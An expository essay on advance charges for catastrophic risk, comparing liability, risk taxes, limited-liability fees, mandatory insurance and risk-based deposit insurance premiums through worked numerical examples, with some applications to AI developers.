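# Charging for imposed catastrophic risk before any harm occurs

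## Why liability after a catastrophe gives too little reason for care

Some activities carry a small chance of harm so large that whoever caused it could never pay for it. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, oil tankers and large banks are the usual examples. The law deals with such harm mainly through liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Lawyers and economists have long doubted that this is enough, and have proposed various ways to make firms pay for the risk itself, or set money aside, before anything goes wrong. An advance charge is any payment that depends on the risk a firm imposes and is due whether or not harm follows.

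The economic argument starts with externalities, which are costs or benefits of an activity that do not fully fall on the person carrying it out. *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (Logue 2016) uses the standard example of a manufacturer whose factory pollutes the surroundings. Because she bears only a small fraction of the damage, she may spend too little on cleaner equipment and produce too much. Economists treat too little care and too much activity as separate problems, and a remedy can fix one without fixing the other.

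Unlike smoke, which does damage every day, an explosion may never happen, so economists measure its risk by expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 1% chance of a $1 million loss is an expected harm of $10,000. This measure treats a remote disaster as equal to steady small losses with the same expected total, which is a strong assumption at the extremes. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, applies it to human extinction and equates a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing everyone with more than 700,000 certain deaths.

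### How liability works when the firm can pay

In principle, liability handles all of this without anyone in government estimating a probability. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident costs its victims h. Society does best at the level of care that makes this total as small as possible:

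x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the firm must pay h whenever it causes an accident, however careful it was. Its own costs are then x + p(x)h as well, and the cheapest course for the firm is also the best one for everybody. Under the negligence rule, which is the commoner of the two, the firm pays only if its care fell short of a standard that the courts set. If the courts set the standard correctly the firm meets it, because meeting it wipes out the liability altogether. (The negligence rule does have a known leak. A careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it has too little reason to run less of the activity.)

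Logue sees a practical advantage in liability, because a court that acts after an accident has to measure the harm, while an official who charges beforehand has to guess how much harm will happen, to whom and when. Under liability the firm has to guess instead, but a large commercial firm probably knows its own plant better than an official does. Shavell notes that liability also costs little to run when accidents are rare, since courts act only once there is a victim. An advance charge gives up some of these advantages.

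### The judgment-proof problem

All of that assumes the firm can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the damages a court could award, so even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the claim is large enough. The standard analysis is Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*, which credits J. S. Summers with an earlier treatment of the effect on care. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. In the formula, the firm's assets, y, replace h, so the firm minimises x + p(x)y. The smaller its assets are relative to the harm, the less care it takes, and under strict liability a firm with few enough assets takes none.

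Suppose a firm with $500 million of assets owns a plant that could cause $10 billion of harm. The chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut it to 1 in 2,000.

The precaution cuts expected harm from $10 million a year ($10 billion divided by 1,000) to $5 million. It costs $2 million, so society gains a net $3 million a year. But a court can take at most $500 million from the firm, so the precaution reduces the firm's expected liability only from $500,000 a year to $250,000. The firm would be spending $2 million to save $250,000, so it skips the precaution. This can happen even if the managers aren't reckless and know the odds exactly.

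Under strict liability, the firm would need assets of $4 billion, eight times what it has, before it would pay for the precaution. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, as Shavell found it does in general, because taking proper care frees the firm from liability entirely instead of merely making it less likely. If the courts treat the precaution as the required standard, a firm that skips it faces expected liability of one-thousandth of its assets each year, and a firm that takes it faces none. Assets of $2 billion would then be enough, but that is still four times what this firm has.

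Liability distorts the decision to run the plant at all, if anything, more than the decision to take care. Without the precaution, the plant imposes $10 million a year of expected harm on the people around it, but the risk costs the firm only $500,000. The owners will therefore keep it open if it makes $1 million a year before accident costs. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it expects to lose at most its assets of $100 million. A safety regulator could order the first firm to take the precaution, but the order would not charge it for the $5 million of expected harm that remained, so a plant that ought to close could comply and stay open.

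Shavell showed that a shortage of assets also weakens the firm's motive to insure. If the firm did not take the precaution, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 million a year, and $9.5 million of that would pay for losses the firm could otherwise leave with the victims. Owners who are indifferent to risk would buy no cover, and even cautious owners go without once their assets are small enough compared with the harm.

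The model covers only liability, and people have other reasons to avoid blowing up a plant. One is prison, and Shavell mentions criminal penalties as a way to deter people who have too few assets for the threat of damages to deter them. Conscience and reputation presumably matter too. But the model also takes the firm's assets as given, while a parent company can put its most dangerous plant into a subsidiary that owns little else. The accident may also wreck the plant, which leaves less for a court to take, though the owners' total loss still stops at $500 million. The $250,000 is best read as the incentive from the threat of damages, on assumptions that in some ways favor liability.

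### Harm that never comes to judgment

A firm with plenty of money can also escape liability because nobody successfully sues it. Shavell listed this separately from inability to pay in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Later writers tended to conflate the two, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for separating them again in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*.

The liability system can fix only one of these problems. If courts catch a solvent polluter only half the time, they can double the damages when they do, so that its expected payment matches the harm it causes. Doubling damages has no effect on the owner of the $10 billion plant, who has already lost everything at $500 million. The effects of the two problems also multiply. If investigators have only an even chance of tracing a disaster to that firm, its expected liability falls from $500,000 a year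 to $250,000, and its savings from taking the precaution fall to $125,000.

Harm that appears late is especially likely to go uncompensated. People who breathe an odourless carcinogen may not know they were exposed, and by the time they fall ill there may be several possible causes and no way to tell which was responsible. Courts have traditionally held a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss exceeds 50%. Shavell's survey of accident law points out that a firm that expects to fall below that threshold has no motive to reduce the risk. A factory that caused 40% of the otherwise indistinguishable cancers in a district could pay for none of them, while one that caused 60% could pay for them all. Delay can also weaken managers' incentives. Logue, who generally defends charging after the event, grants that executives who expect to have left before any judgment have much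 the same reason to ignore it as an owner with no money.

Liability also gives little reason for care when the harm would be so large that no court would survive to award damages. Johnson contrasts this with *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the 1868 English case from which modern strict liability descends. The court held that a person who keeps something dangerous on his land does so "at his peril", which made sense because a court could make him pay the neighbours. A risk to the planet puts everyone in peril. One of Johnson's two cases is a particle collider that an American government laboratory started up in 2000. One risk model had put a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that it would create a particle which, on a speculative theory, might eventually destroy the Earth. A second version of the laboratory's safety report gave 1 in 100,000. The prospect of damages could hardly have affected the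 decision to start the collider.

Some writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the same problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a definition of "uninsurable" risks as those whose harms could be too large for anyone to enforce a damages award in practice. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and adds that governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is existential, which leaves no payer of last resort.

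Even without liability, people have a reason to avoid a catastrophe that would harm them too, but that reason may not be enough to deter them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy a powerful AI system. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it. Each rival compares going first with letting the other go first. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the prospect of a bigger catastrophe does not slow the race. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a rival will go ahead anyway, at about the same risk. An operator without such a rival does take its own destruction into account, but it still ignores what everyone else would lose.

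### The proposed remedies

The table lists ordinary liability first, for comparison. Under each of the other remedies, payment, or at least a binding promise to pay, comes before an ordinary injury lawsuit would begin.

| Remedy | When money is committed | Who receives it | Must anyone state a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | After harm and a judgment | Victims | No; the court measures the loss |
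| Risk tax, set equal to expected harm | While the activity runs | The state | Yes |
| Risk-based premium, an insurance or guarantee fee that rises with measured risk | At the start of each period of cover | The insurer or public guarantee fund | Yes, or borrow an estimate from market prices |
| Assurance bond, money or a third party's guarantee | Before the activity starts | A custodian, who returns it if no harm results | Not if the worst plausible loss sets the amount |
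| Retrospective assessment, a bill to every firm in an industry | Promised beforehand, paid after one member's failure | Those whom the failed member harmed, or a fund for them | No |
| Flat levy on a hazardous product | At production or sale | An earmarked fund | No; the quantity sets the bill |
| Medical monitoring, court-ordered payment for health checks | After exposure, before illness | The people exposed | Roughly; a court must find that exposure raised the risk |

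Bonds are one type of financial responsibility requirement. These requirements make a firm prove that it could pay for harm through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own assets. They include the minimum asset rules that Shavell (2005) analysed in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

Much of the dispute depends on the last column. The 1-in-1,000 figure for the plant was assumed for the example, and nobody could infer it from the plant's history. A plant would go thirty years without a disaster about 97% of the time if the yearly odds were 1 in 1,000, and 99.7% of the time if they were 1 in 10,000. Yet a tax equal to expected harm would be $10 million a year at the first figure and $1 million at the second. The odds also determine whether the precaution is worthwhile. If it halves the risk, whatever the risk is, it pays for itself only when the starting odds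 are worse than 1 in 2,500. An official who is wrong by a factor of three could therefore push the firm into spending $2 million a year on a precaution that isn't worth it, or let the firm skip one that society needs.

American nuclear operators used to pay the government a fee for indemnity against accidents. The fee was a plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier, so no one had to estimate the chance of an accident. Trout objects that such a fee could have encouraged care only in choosing how big a plant to build.

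## The case for a tax equal to expected harm

That old nuclear fee would have been a risk tax if it had depended on the odds of an accident as well as the size of the plant. Under such a tax, the state calculates a plant's expected harm each year and bills the owner for that amount. Economists call such charges Pigouvian taxes, after A. C. Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm bystanders.

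The plant in the earlier example has $500 million of assets and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, so the tax is $10 million a year. The $2 million precaution would halve the chance and cut the tax to $5 million. The owner takes it, because the precaution and the lower tax together come to $7 million rather than $10 million. The threat of damages couldn't achieve this, because the precaution reduced expected liability by only $250,000 a year. The firm could never pay $10 billion in damages, but it can pay a tax of $5 million or $10 million in any year when the plant is reasonably profitable.

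The tax also corrects the owner's decision about whether to run the plant. Under liability, the owner would keep open a plant that earned $1 million a year, but under the tax it would have to earn at least $7 million to cover the precaution and the remaining expected harm. A plant that earns less is a net loss to the public.

A tax on expected harm is due before anyone is hurt, so nobody has to find a defendant or prove what caused a tumour thirty years after exposure. A factory that causes 40% of a district's cancers might pay for none of them in court, but under the tax it would pay for 40%. Charging early also helps to influence short-sighted executives. Logue grants that even they would find it hard to ignore a tax.

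To set the tax, an official needs to know only the expected harm. A safety order requires more information because, as Logue explains, an official who orders a particular piece of equipment needs to know what it costs and whether something else would do the job for less. Under the tax, if the precaution turned out to cost $6 million, the owner would rightly refuse it, because it prevents only $5 million of expected harm.

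A tax also has practical advantages. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that firms already know how to file taxes and governments already know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax bills by a simple majority. Their survey lists catastrophic risk among the costs AI imposes on outsiders, and difficulty of measurement among the main drawbacks of taxing it.

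The tax does not by itself compensate anyone. If it raised $5 million a year and a $10 billion disaster happened once every 2,000 years on average, the state would break even in the very long run. But if the disaster came in year ten, the state would have collected only $50 million. The case for the tax rests on incentives and does not settle whether selling permission to endanger people is acceptable.

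### How wrong can the tax be?

Nobody really knows that the odds are 1 in 1,000. Engineers can estimate them, with disputed success, but suppose the official gets them wrong and the tax comes out at k times the right amount. The owner then owes 10k million dollars without the precaution and 5k million with it, so the owner takes the precaution if

2 + 5k < 10k, which means k > 0.4.

Suppose also that the plant earns $30 million a year before precaution and tax. With the precaution in place, it stays open as long as

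30 − 2 − 5k > 0, which means k < 5.6.

The right outcome is for the plant to stay open and take the precaution. If its earnings measure its value to society, it is worth $23 million a year after subtracting the cost of the precaution and the remaining expected harm. The owner therefore makes the right choice for any k between 0.4 and 5.6. This means the official can put the yearly chance of disaster anywhere from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 180 without changing what the owner does.

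That is a lot of room for error, but much of it comes from the numbers in the example. The precaution prevents two and a half times its cost in expected harm, and the plant earns far more than the $7 million it needs. A plant earning $8 million would close if the tax were more than 20% too high, and a precaution costing $4.5 million would not be taken if the tax were more than 10% too low. But a slightly wrong tax mainly changes close decisions like these, where the losses are small. Wrongly closing the $8 million plant loses society $1 million a year, and skipping the $4.5 million precaution loses it $500,000.

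Estimates of catastrophic risk can be very wrong. The two estimates for the particle collider differed by a factor of ten. The owner of the $30 million plant would skip the precaution if the tax were ten times too low, and would close a plant worth $23 million a year if it were ten times too high.

### When the tax leaves out the precaution

The calculation also assumed that the official is wrong by the same multiple whether or not the owner takes the precaution. Suppose instead that the official charges every plant of this kind a flat $10 million. The owner then pays $10 million in total without the precaution and $12 million with it, and so skips it. Doubling the tax raises these totals to $20 million and $22 million, so the owner still skips it. The owner would take the precaution if it cut the tax by $5 million, but the official can offer that cut only by checking that the equipment is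 there and working.

Two papers by Shavell on taxes and liability focus on this problem. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) gives a short mathematical version of the argument and came out in a journal the next year. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution* (2011) is longer and makes the argument mostly in words. Shavell wanted to explain why governments rarely use corrective taxes outside pollution, though economists had recommended them for decades. Governments instead rely on liability for harms such as oil spills, crane accidents and car crashes.

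His answer is mostly that an accurate tax requires more information. A court can wait and measure the harm, but to set the tax accurately the state must know every variable that significantly affects expected harm. For an oil tanker, it must know the strength of the hull, the training of the crew, whether a pilot boat guides the ship into port, and how much fishing and tourism the coast has.

In the first version of his model, firms differ in how dangerous they are, but the state can tax only the amount of activity, such as the oil shipped, so the best tax charges every firm the average expected harm per unit. Safe firms then ship too little and dangerous ones too much. Liability charges each firm according to its own danger, but victims sue only with probability p, so each firm expects to pay only that fraction of the harm and ships too much. Liability does better than the tax when p is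 above some threshold, and the tax does better when the firms are much alike.

In the second version, the firms are identical and can take precautions that the tax doesn't cover. Under the tax they take none, so shipping is more dangerous than it should be, although they choose the right amount of it given that danger. Under liability they take some precautions, but too few, because they might escape suit.

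Shavell concludes that the state should use liability as fully as possible and tax only the expected harm that liability doesn't cover, which is a fraction 1 − p of the total. The longer paper uses dogs as an example. Liability for bites gives owners a reason to use a lead, but a tax on owning a dog does not. The tax does discourage people from keeping dogs that bark and foul the pavement, which nobody sues over.

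Combining liability with a flat tax can work very well. Suppose the plant belongs to a firm that could pay the whole $10 billion, and that victims would succeed in suing it half the time. Its expected liability is $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, so it spends the $2 million. A flat tax of $2.5 million then covers the rest of the expected harm. The official needs a reasonable idea of how such a firm will behave, but doesn't have to inspect its equipment.

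### When the firm has almost nothing to lose

The mathematical model assumes that a firm can pay whatever a court awards. Shavell acknowledges this in a footnote. He adds that a shortage of assets is a less serious problem for a tax, since a firm can often pay the expected harm even when it could not pay for the actual harm. He doesn't work out how such a shortage would affect his recommendation.

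The owner with $500 million can pay for a twentieth of the disaster, so the tax covers the other nineteen-twentieths of the expected harm, which is $9.5 million a year without the precaution. The table compares the owner's yearly costs under different charges.

| Owner and charge | Cost without precaution | Cost with precaution, including its price | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million in assets, liability only | $0.5 million | $2.25 million | No |
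| $500 million, liability plus a flat $9.5 million tax | $10 million | $11.75 million | No |
| $500 million, liability plus a tax that falls from $9.5 million to $4.75 million with the precaution | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Able to pay in full but sued half the time, liability plus a flat $2.5 million tax | $7.5 million | $7 million | Yes |

In Shavell's scheme, liability motivates the owner to take precautions, so the tax can be crude. Here liability is far too weak to do that. Unless the owner has $4 billion, the amount at which liability alone would justify the precaution, the official has to take the precaution into account when setting the tax.

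Limited assets can also weaken an owner's incentive to reduce harm more than a low chance of being sued does. A stronger containment building might leave the odds of an accident unchanged but cut the loss from $10 billion to $5 billion. A rich firm that expects victims to sue half the time would still gain half of the benefit. An owner with $500 million would gain nothing, because either accident would take everything it has.

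Keeping full liability is still sensible because it adds a weak incentive in the right direction. Shavell warns in his longer paper that a firm facing both a full tax and strict liability pays twice for the same harm. The overcharge is large for a solvent firm, but only 5% for this one, well within the tolerance. When assets are this small, even the flat $10 million tax, unlike liability, forces plants to close if they skip the precaution and earn less than the $10 million of harm they can expect to cause.

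### A few rates instead of one

The official could sort firms into a few groups by risk and charge each group its average expected harm, rather than set one flat rate or calculate a separate tax for every firm. Galle (2015) argues in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* that even modest information in advance sharply reduces the waste from treating different firms alike. In Galle's simulation, three rates caused a quarter as much waste as a single rate. For plants like the one in the example, two rates would be enough: $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it.

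Galle's article opens with a case in which liability failed. Staff at a Texas clinic gave a four-year-old girl the wrong dose of a sedative, and she died. Her parents won $34.6 million, but the clinic's owner had already taken the assets out of the firm and paid none of it. For e-cigarettes, whose makers might be similarly hard to collect from, Galle raises the possibility of a tax equal to the average damages that officials expect per device, which the state would collect before anyone could go bankrupt. He also worries that large firms would lobby to cancel a penalty before it came due. (They can lobby against a tax as well, but not so easily get back what they have already paid.)

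In his reply, Logue concedes the point about firms that cannot pay but disputes much of the rest. He argues that grouping firms by risk helps only if officials can tell which firm belongs in which group. If enough dangerous firms pass themselves off as safe, grouping could be worse than charging every firm the same. On lobbying, he replies that a legislature could set up a permanent scheme, like compensation for injured workers, that makes firms pay automatically once a victim proves harm. The people it protects would have reason to defend it. Logue also notes that measuring harm afterwards gives a single figure for both what the victim should receive and what the firm should pay.

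Logue would prefer to make firms buy liability insurance. He expects insurers to set better rates than an agency would, because they have claims data and can lose business or money if they misprice a risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the most advanced AI systems. Premiums that follow the risk would make firms pay for expected losses before any harm occurs, but only if the law requires the cover. Logue admits some difficulties, including state limits on premiums and the awkwardness of letting an insurer shut down a business by refusing to cover it.

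This reply is more convincing for cars and consumer products than for the $10 billion plant. An insurer learns about car crashes from many claims. It has no comparable record of a disaster that happens once in 1,000 years, so it would have to make much the same estimate as the tax official. It would also need $10 billion of its own, or the shortage of assets would move from the plant to the insurer.

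### Charging for limited liability

Another proposal is meant to get the missing information from the firms. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, proposes charging companies for this protection. A firm could pay an annual charge scaled to its size, or pay nothing and let victims pursue the owners' other wealth.

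Simkovic argues that people inside an industry usually learn about its dangers first. Many tobacco company scientists believed in the 1950s that smoking was harmful, but the industry was still publicly denying in 1999 that there was proof. If similar firms must either pay a similar charge or give up limited liability, those that know they are dangerous will tend to pay, and the safer ones will tend to give up limited liability. Regulators can then raise the charge and look more closely at groups in which most firms pay, and lower the charge for groups in which few do.

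A firm has little reason to bluff, because it keeps the whole benefit of choosing correctly but shares the cost of any later tax increase with its competitors. This depends on regulators watching groups of firms rather than individual ones. Simkovic notes that if regulators singled out each firm that paid, a risky firm might give up limited liability to avoid attention.

The scheme is clever but has trouble with catastrophes. Suppose the owners of the plant have another $1 billion that a court could reach. Without the precaution, giving up limited liability would have an expected cost to them of one-thousandth of that, or $1 million a year, so they would give it up rather than pay a higher charge. The expected harm left uncovered under limited liability is $9.5 million a year. If regulators tried to charge that much, the owners would give up limited liability and still leave others with $8.5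 million a year of expected harm. The firm would look low-risk, although the owners' choice would reflect how much they personally could lose. Simkovic lists investors' wealth among the factors that make the signal less clear, and accepts that unlimited liability is hard to collect on.

Rare disasters also provide less evidence to learn from. Simkovic says that near misses and small losses build up as an industry grows, and that insiders notice them early. But a plant that can go a thousand years without a disaster may provide few such clues. His fallback argument is that the uncovered losses are certainly greater than zero, so even a modest charge is better than none. That seems right, but a uniform charge for a whole group gives each firm little reason to add the precaution.

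### When the firm doesn't believe in the risk

Even a firm with unlimited money responds to liability according to its own estimate of the risk. If the plant's owner could pay all $10 billion but is convinced that the odds are 1 in 100,000, the owner expects the precaution to save $50,000 a year in liability and skips it. Under a tax based on the official's estimate of the odds, the owner's opinion of the risk doesn't change the bill.

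Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this kind of disagreement. A developer has an AI system that may harm the public, and it expects less harm than society does. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it uses any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

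A tax on the damage that actually occurs works when the two sides agree about the risk. It fails when they don't, and a developer who is certain that there will be no harm always releases. For a tax on expected damage, the regulator uses society's estimate. In the second period, the tax that produces the right decision is, for each user of the system,

N × S + (S − D)

Here N is the number of households, S is the harm society expects each household to suffer per user, and D is the developer's lower estimate of that harm. The first part is the ordinary risk tax. The second corrects for the developer underestimating the harm it will suffer itself. This correction is at most 1/N of the ordinary risk tax, so it is negligible in a large population.

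The first period is harder. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it values testing more than society does and tests on too many people. A tax that corrected for this would have to depend on what the developer privately believes, and developers would pretend to be gloomier than they are in order to pay less. Without that information, the regulator can only set a rate that suits developers on average. Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control does better. The regulator limits the size of the test and then approves or blocks the release, which gives the best possible outcome in their model. (A tax could do the same if it confiscated the revenue of any developer who chose the wrong numbers, but that is a ban in all but name.)

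They also consider the case where taxes cannot exceed the developer's sales revenue. The tax on actual damage then fails in both periods, even if everyone agrees about the risk. The tax on expected damage still works in the second period. If the tax would take all the revenue, the developer has no profit left and still expects to suffer some of the harm itself, so it withdraws the system, as society would want. This tax fails in the first period because the developer wants the information from a test even when the expected damage per user exceeds the price. Because of the cap, the developer pays only part of the tax, so it tests on too many people.

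So a firm can't always pay for expected harm, even though it is far smaller than the harm a disaster would cause. The plant can pay out of $30 million of earnings, but a venture may not be able to if it creates its risk before it has any revenue or, like the particle collider, has nothing to sell.

The advantage of testing and approval depends on the model's assumption that the regulator can withdraw a harmful system after the test and prevent any further damage. This assumption matters a great deal for catastrophes because, if the test itself could cause one, the regulator would have to estimate the odds before allowing it, using the same number the tax official needs.

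## The case for risk-based premiums on a public guarantee

Banking has the longest experience of charging for a catastrophic risk in advance, through deposit insurance. This is a promise, usually from a government agency, to repay depositors if their bank cannot. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Congress created in 1933, insures each depositor up to $250,000 at each bank and charges the banks a premium every quarter.

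Pennacchi (2009), in *Deposit Insurance*, gives the usual reasons for insuring deposits. Small savers can't easily judge whether a bank is sound, and frightened depositors who all withdraw at once can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. But insurance also removes depositors' reason to care what the bank does with their money, so they have no need to demand a higher interest rate from a risky bank, as uninsured lenders do. The result is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. The bank's owners keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, and the insurer covers much of the loss if it fails.

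Defenders of risk-based premiums want the insurer to charge banks what depositors would have charged without the guarantee. The state has already agreed to bear the loss, so any shortfall in the premium is a subsidy, and the riskiest banks receive the most. Pecchenino, in *Risk-based Deposit Insurance*, points out that a flat premium breaks a basic principle of insurance, since a bank can add to the insurer's liability without adding to its own costs. The sums can be large, as when taxpayers paid more than $100 billion to resolve the failures of American savings institutions in the 1980s and early 1990s.

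Cheap insurance also brings more money under the guarantee. Most American banks paid nothing for it between 1996 and 2006, and Pennacchi describes how securities firms took advantage by moving hundreds of billions of dollars of customers' cash from uninsured money market funds into insured bank accounts. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2004, those accounts grew by 16.4% a year, while the funds shrank by 3%.

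A private insurer would find this promise hard to keep because banks tend to fail together, so the insurer would need enormous reserves. The state could cover a $10 billion loss because it can tax and print money, but it still has to work out what to charge for the guarantee.

### The guarantee as a put option

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed how to price deposit insurance by treating it as a put option on the bank's assets. A put option lets its holder sell something at a price agreed in advance, which is valuable because the market price may fall below the agreed one. In deposit insurance, the agreed price is what the bank owes. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $10 billion and its assets fall to $9.5 billion. The owners abandon the bank, and the insurer takes over the assets and pays the depositors in full. In effect,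 the bank has sold the insurer $9.5 billion of assets for $10 billion.

Financial economists already had a formula for pricing options. Flanagan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?*, write it out for a bank that has only insured deposits and its owners' capital. Per dollar of deposits, the guarantee is worth

g = Φ(−d₂) − a × Φ(−d₁)

where

d₁ = ln(a) / (σ√T) + σ√T / 2

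d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here a is the bank's assets divided by its deposits, and ln is the natural logarithm. T is the length of the guarantee in years, which Merton took to be the time until the next audit. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the value of the assets. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve comes out below z. The first term is the dollar the insurer pays out, multiplied by the probability that the bank fails. The second is the value of the assets it gets back in those failures, also weighted by probability. (These are not quite real-world probabilities, because the formula assumes that the assets grow on average only at the safe rate of interest.)

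Take a bank whose assets are 5% more than its deposits, so a is 1.05, and a one-year guarantee. If volatility is 3%, d₁ is 1.641 and d₂ is 1.611, and

g = 0.05355 − 1.05 × 0.05036 = 0.00067

That is about 7 basis points, a basis point being one hundredth of one per cent. If volatility is 6%, d₁ is 0.843 and d₂ is 0.783, and

g = 0.21676 − 1.05 × 0.19957 = 0.0072

or about 72 basis points. Doubling the volatility makes the fair premium almost eleven times as large. The chance of failure is four times as high, and the average shortfall in a failure is more than two and a half times as big.

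The same formula gives these premiums for other banks:

| Asset volatility | Fair premium, assets 5% above deposits | Fair premium, assets 10% above deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 basis points | Under 0.1 |
| 4% | 22 | 1 |
| 5% | 45 | 6 |
| 6% | 72 | 15 |

If the bank has $10 billion of deposits, moving from the safer assets to the more volatile ones raises the value of its guarantee from $6.7 million a year to $72.2 million. Under a flat premium, the owners keep the extra $65.5 million, so they would switch even if the new assets destroyed $20 million of value. A risk-based premium would rise by $65.5 million, leaving the owners with the $20 million loss, so they would keep the safer assets. They would also pay a lower premium if they put more of their own money into the bank.

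All of this depends on knowing σ, which nobody observes. An insurer that believed σ was 3% when it was 6% would charge less than a tenth of the fair price. Most bank loans never trade, so their volatility can't be calculated from market prices. Analysts usually infer it from the bank's share price, as Acker and Jacewitz explain in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, but most American banks have no traded shares.

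Acker and Jacewitz apply the formula to four stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. These tokens have market prices, but the data on the issuers' assets had to come from the issuers' disclosures. The estimated annual price of a guarantee ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents per dollar, depending on the issuer and the date. For most issuers, it jumped during the banking trouble of March 2023. Even with frequent price data, a fair premium can change a great deal within months.

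The bell curve may be wrong as well. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, argued that sudden large changes in asset prices are much more common than it implies, so a formula based on it greatly underestimates the fair premium. Such a formula also overstates how much supervision helps. An examiner who watches a bank constantly can close it just as its capital runs out if asset values move smoothly, but if they can jump, the bank may owe far more than its assets are worth before anyone can act. McCulloch looked only at losses from changes in interest rates, measured with US government bond prices from after 1951, so the work leaves out bad loans and fraud.

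### Why the fair premium exceeds the average loss

A risk tax would equal expected harm. Pennacchi argues that a deposit insurer charging only its expected losses would still be undercharging, because bank failures cluster in recessions. Car crashes happen at about the same rate every year, so a car insurer with many customers can predict its claims. A deposit insurer makes a little money in most years and loses a lot when everyone else is short of money too, and private investors want extra payment for taking on that kind of risk.

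The interest that banks pay on uninsured debt reflects the market price of this risk. In Pennacchi's example, a five-year Treasury note pays 4% and a bank's five-year note pays 6%. The difference of two percentage points, called the spread, is the fair premium for insuring the bank's note, because an investor who bought the note and paid 2% for insurance would earn the same safe 4%. Studies of company bonds find that spreads are larger than the average loss from default.

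Charging only the average loss would also encourage banks to take risks tied to the state of the economy. Pennacchi compares two banks whose assets are equally volatile, but one bank's assets are twice as closely tied to the economy. That bank's assets earn more on average, so it costs the insurer less on average, and a premium equal to expected loss would give it a discount. But its failures would come in the worst recessions, and if many banks pursued the discount, they would be more likely to fail together. Lee, Lin and Tsai (2015), in *The pricing of deposit insurance in the presence of systematic risk*, use a version of Merton's model that allows for joint failures and similarly find that premiums based on each bank's own chance of failing are too low, and that big banks should pay more than small ones.

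Even the market price is too low in another respect, because it covers only what the insurer would pay to depositors. A bank failure also hurts businesses that can't quickly find another lender, and it may start runs on other banks. A perfectly fair premium leaves out these wider losses, whereas the owner of the chemical plant was to be taxed on the whole $10 billion of damage.

### When the bank knows more than the insurer

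A bank usually knows more about its loans than the insurer does. The insurer might try to get banks to reveal what they know by offering a choice of terms, much as Simkovic's charge for limited liability was meant to. A bank that declared itself safe would get a low premium but have to hold more capital. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992), in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, found that in a competitive banking market no such set of terms can both be fair to every bank and make banks report their risk truthfully.

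The numbers above show why. Suppose there are two banks, each with $10 billion of deposits and assets worth 5% more than its deposits. The cautious bank's assets have 3% volatility and the risky bank's have 6%, but only the banks know which is which. Competition has already removed any profit from lending or taking deposits.

- If the risky bank tells the truth, it pays $72.2 million for a guarantee worth $72.2 million and gains nothing.
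- If it poses as the cautious one, it pays $6.7 million for the same guarantee and gains $65.5 million.

The risky bank therefore claims to be cautious. The insurer can respond by requiring any bank that makes this claim to hold assets 10% above its deposits. The guarantee is then worth about $15 million to the risky bank and almost nothing to the cautious one. Since the fair price for a cautious bank is close to zero, the risky bank still gains about $15 million by lying. If raising the extra capital costs nothing, it will raise the capital and lie. If raising it costs $15 million or more, lying is no longer profitable, but the honest cautious bank has to bear the same cost with no profit to cover it, and leaves the business.

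This problem can be solved if banks already earn some profit. If each made $20 million a year from its depositors, the cautious bank could pay $15 million for extra capital and stay open, and the risky one would do no better by lying. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that the insurer must subsidise deposits. They also see a conflict between deregulating banks and charging them fairly, because rules that protect banks from competition give them the profits they need to report their risk honestly and stay in business.

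They allow one exception, for an insurer less averse to risk than anyone else in the economy. Such an insurer can offer a price that it considers fair but that the banks' owners consider a bargain, which again leaves the banks with some surplus. A government may fit that description, since it can spread a loss over every taxpayer. Pennacchi's argument is a reason for caution, because a government that charges less than the market price for recession risk attracts more of it.

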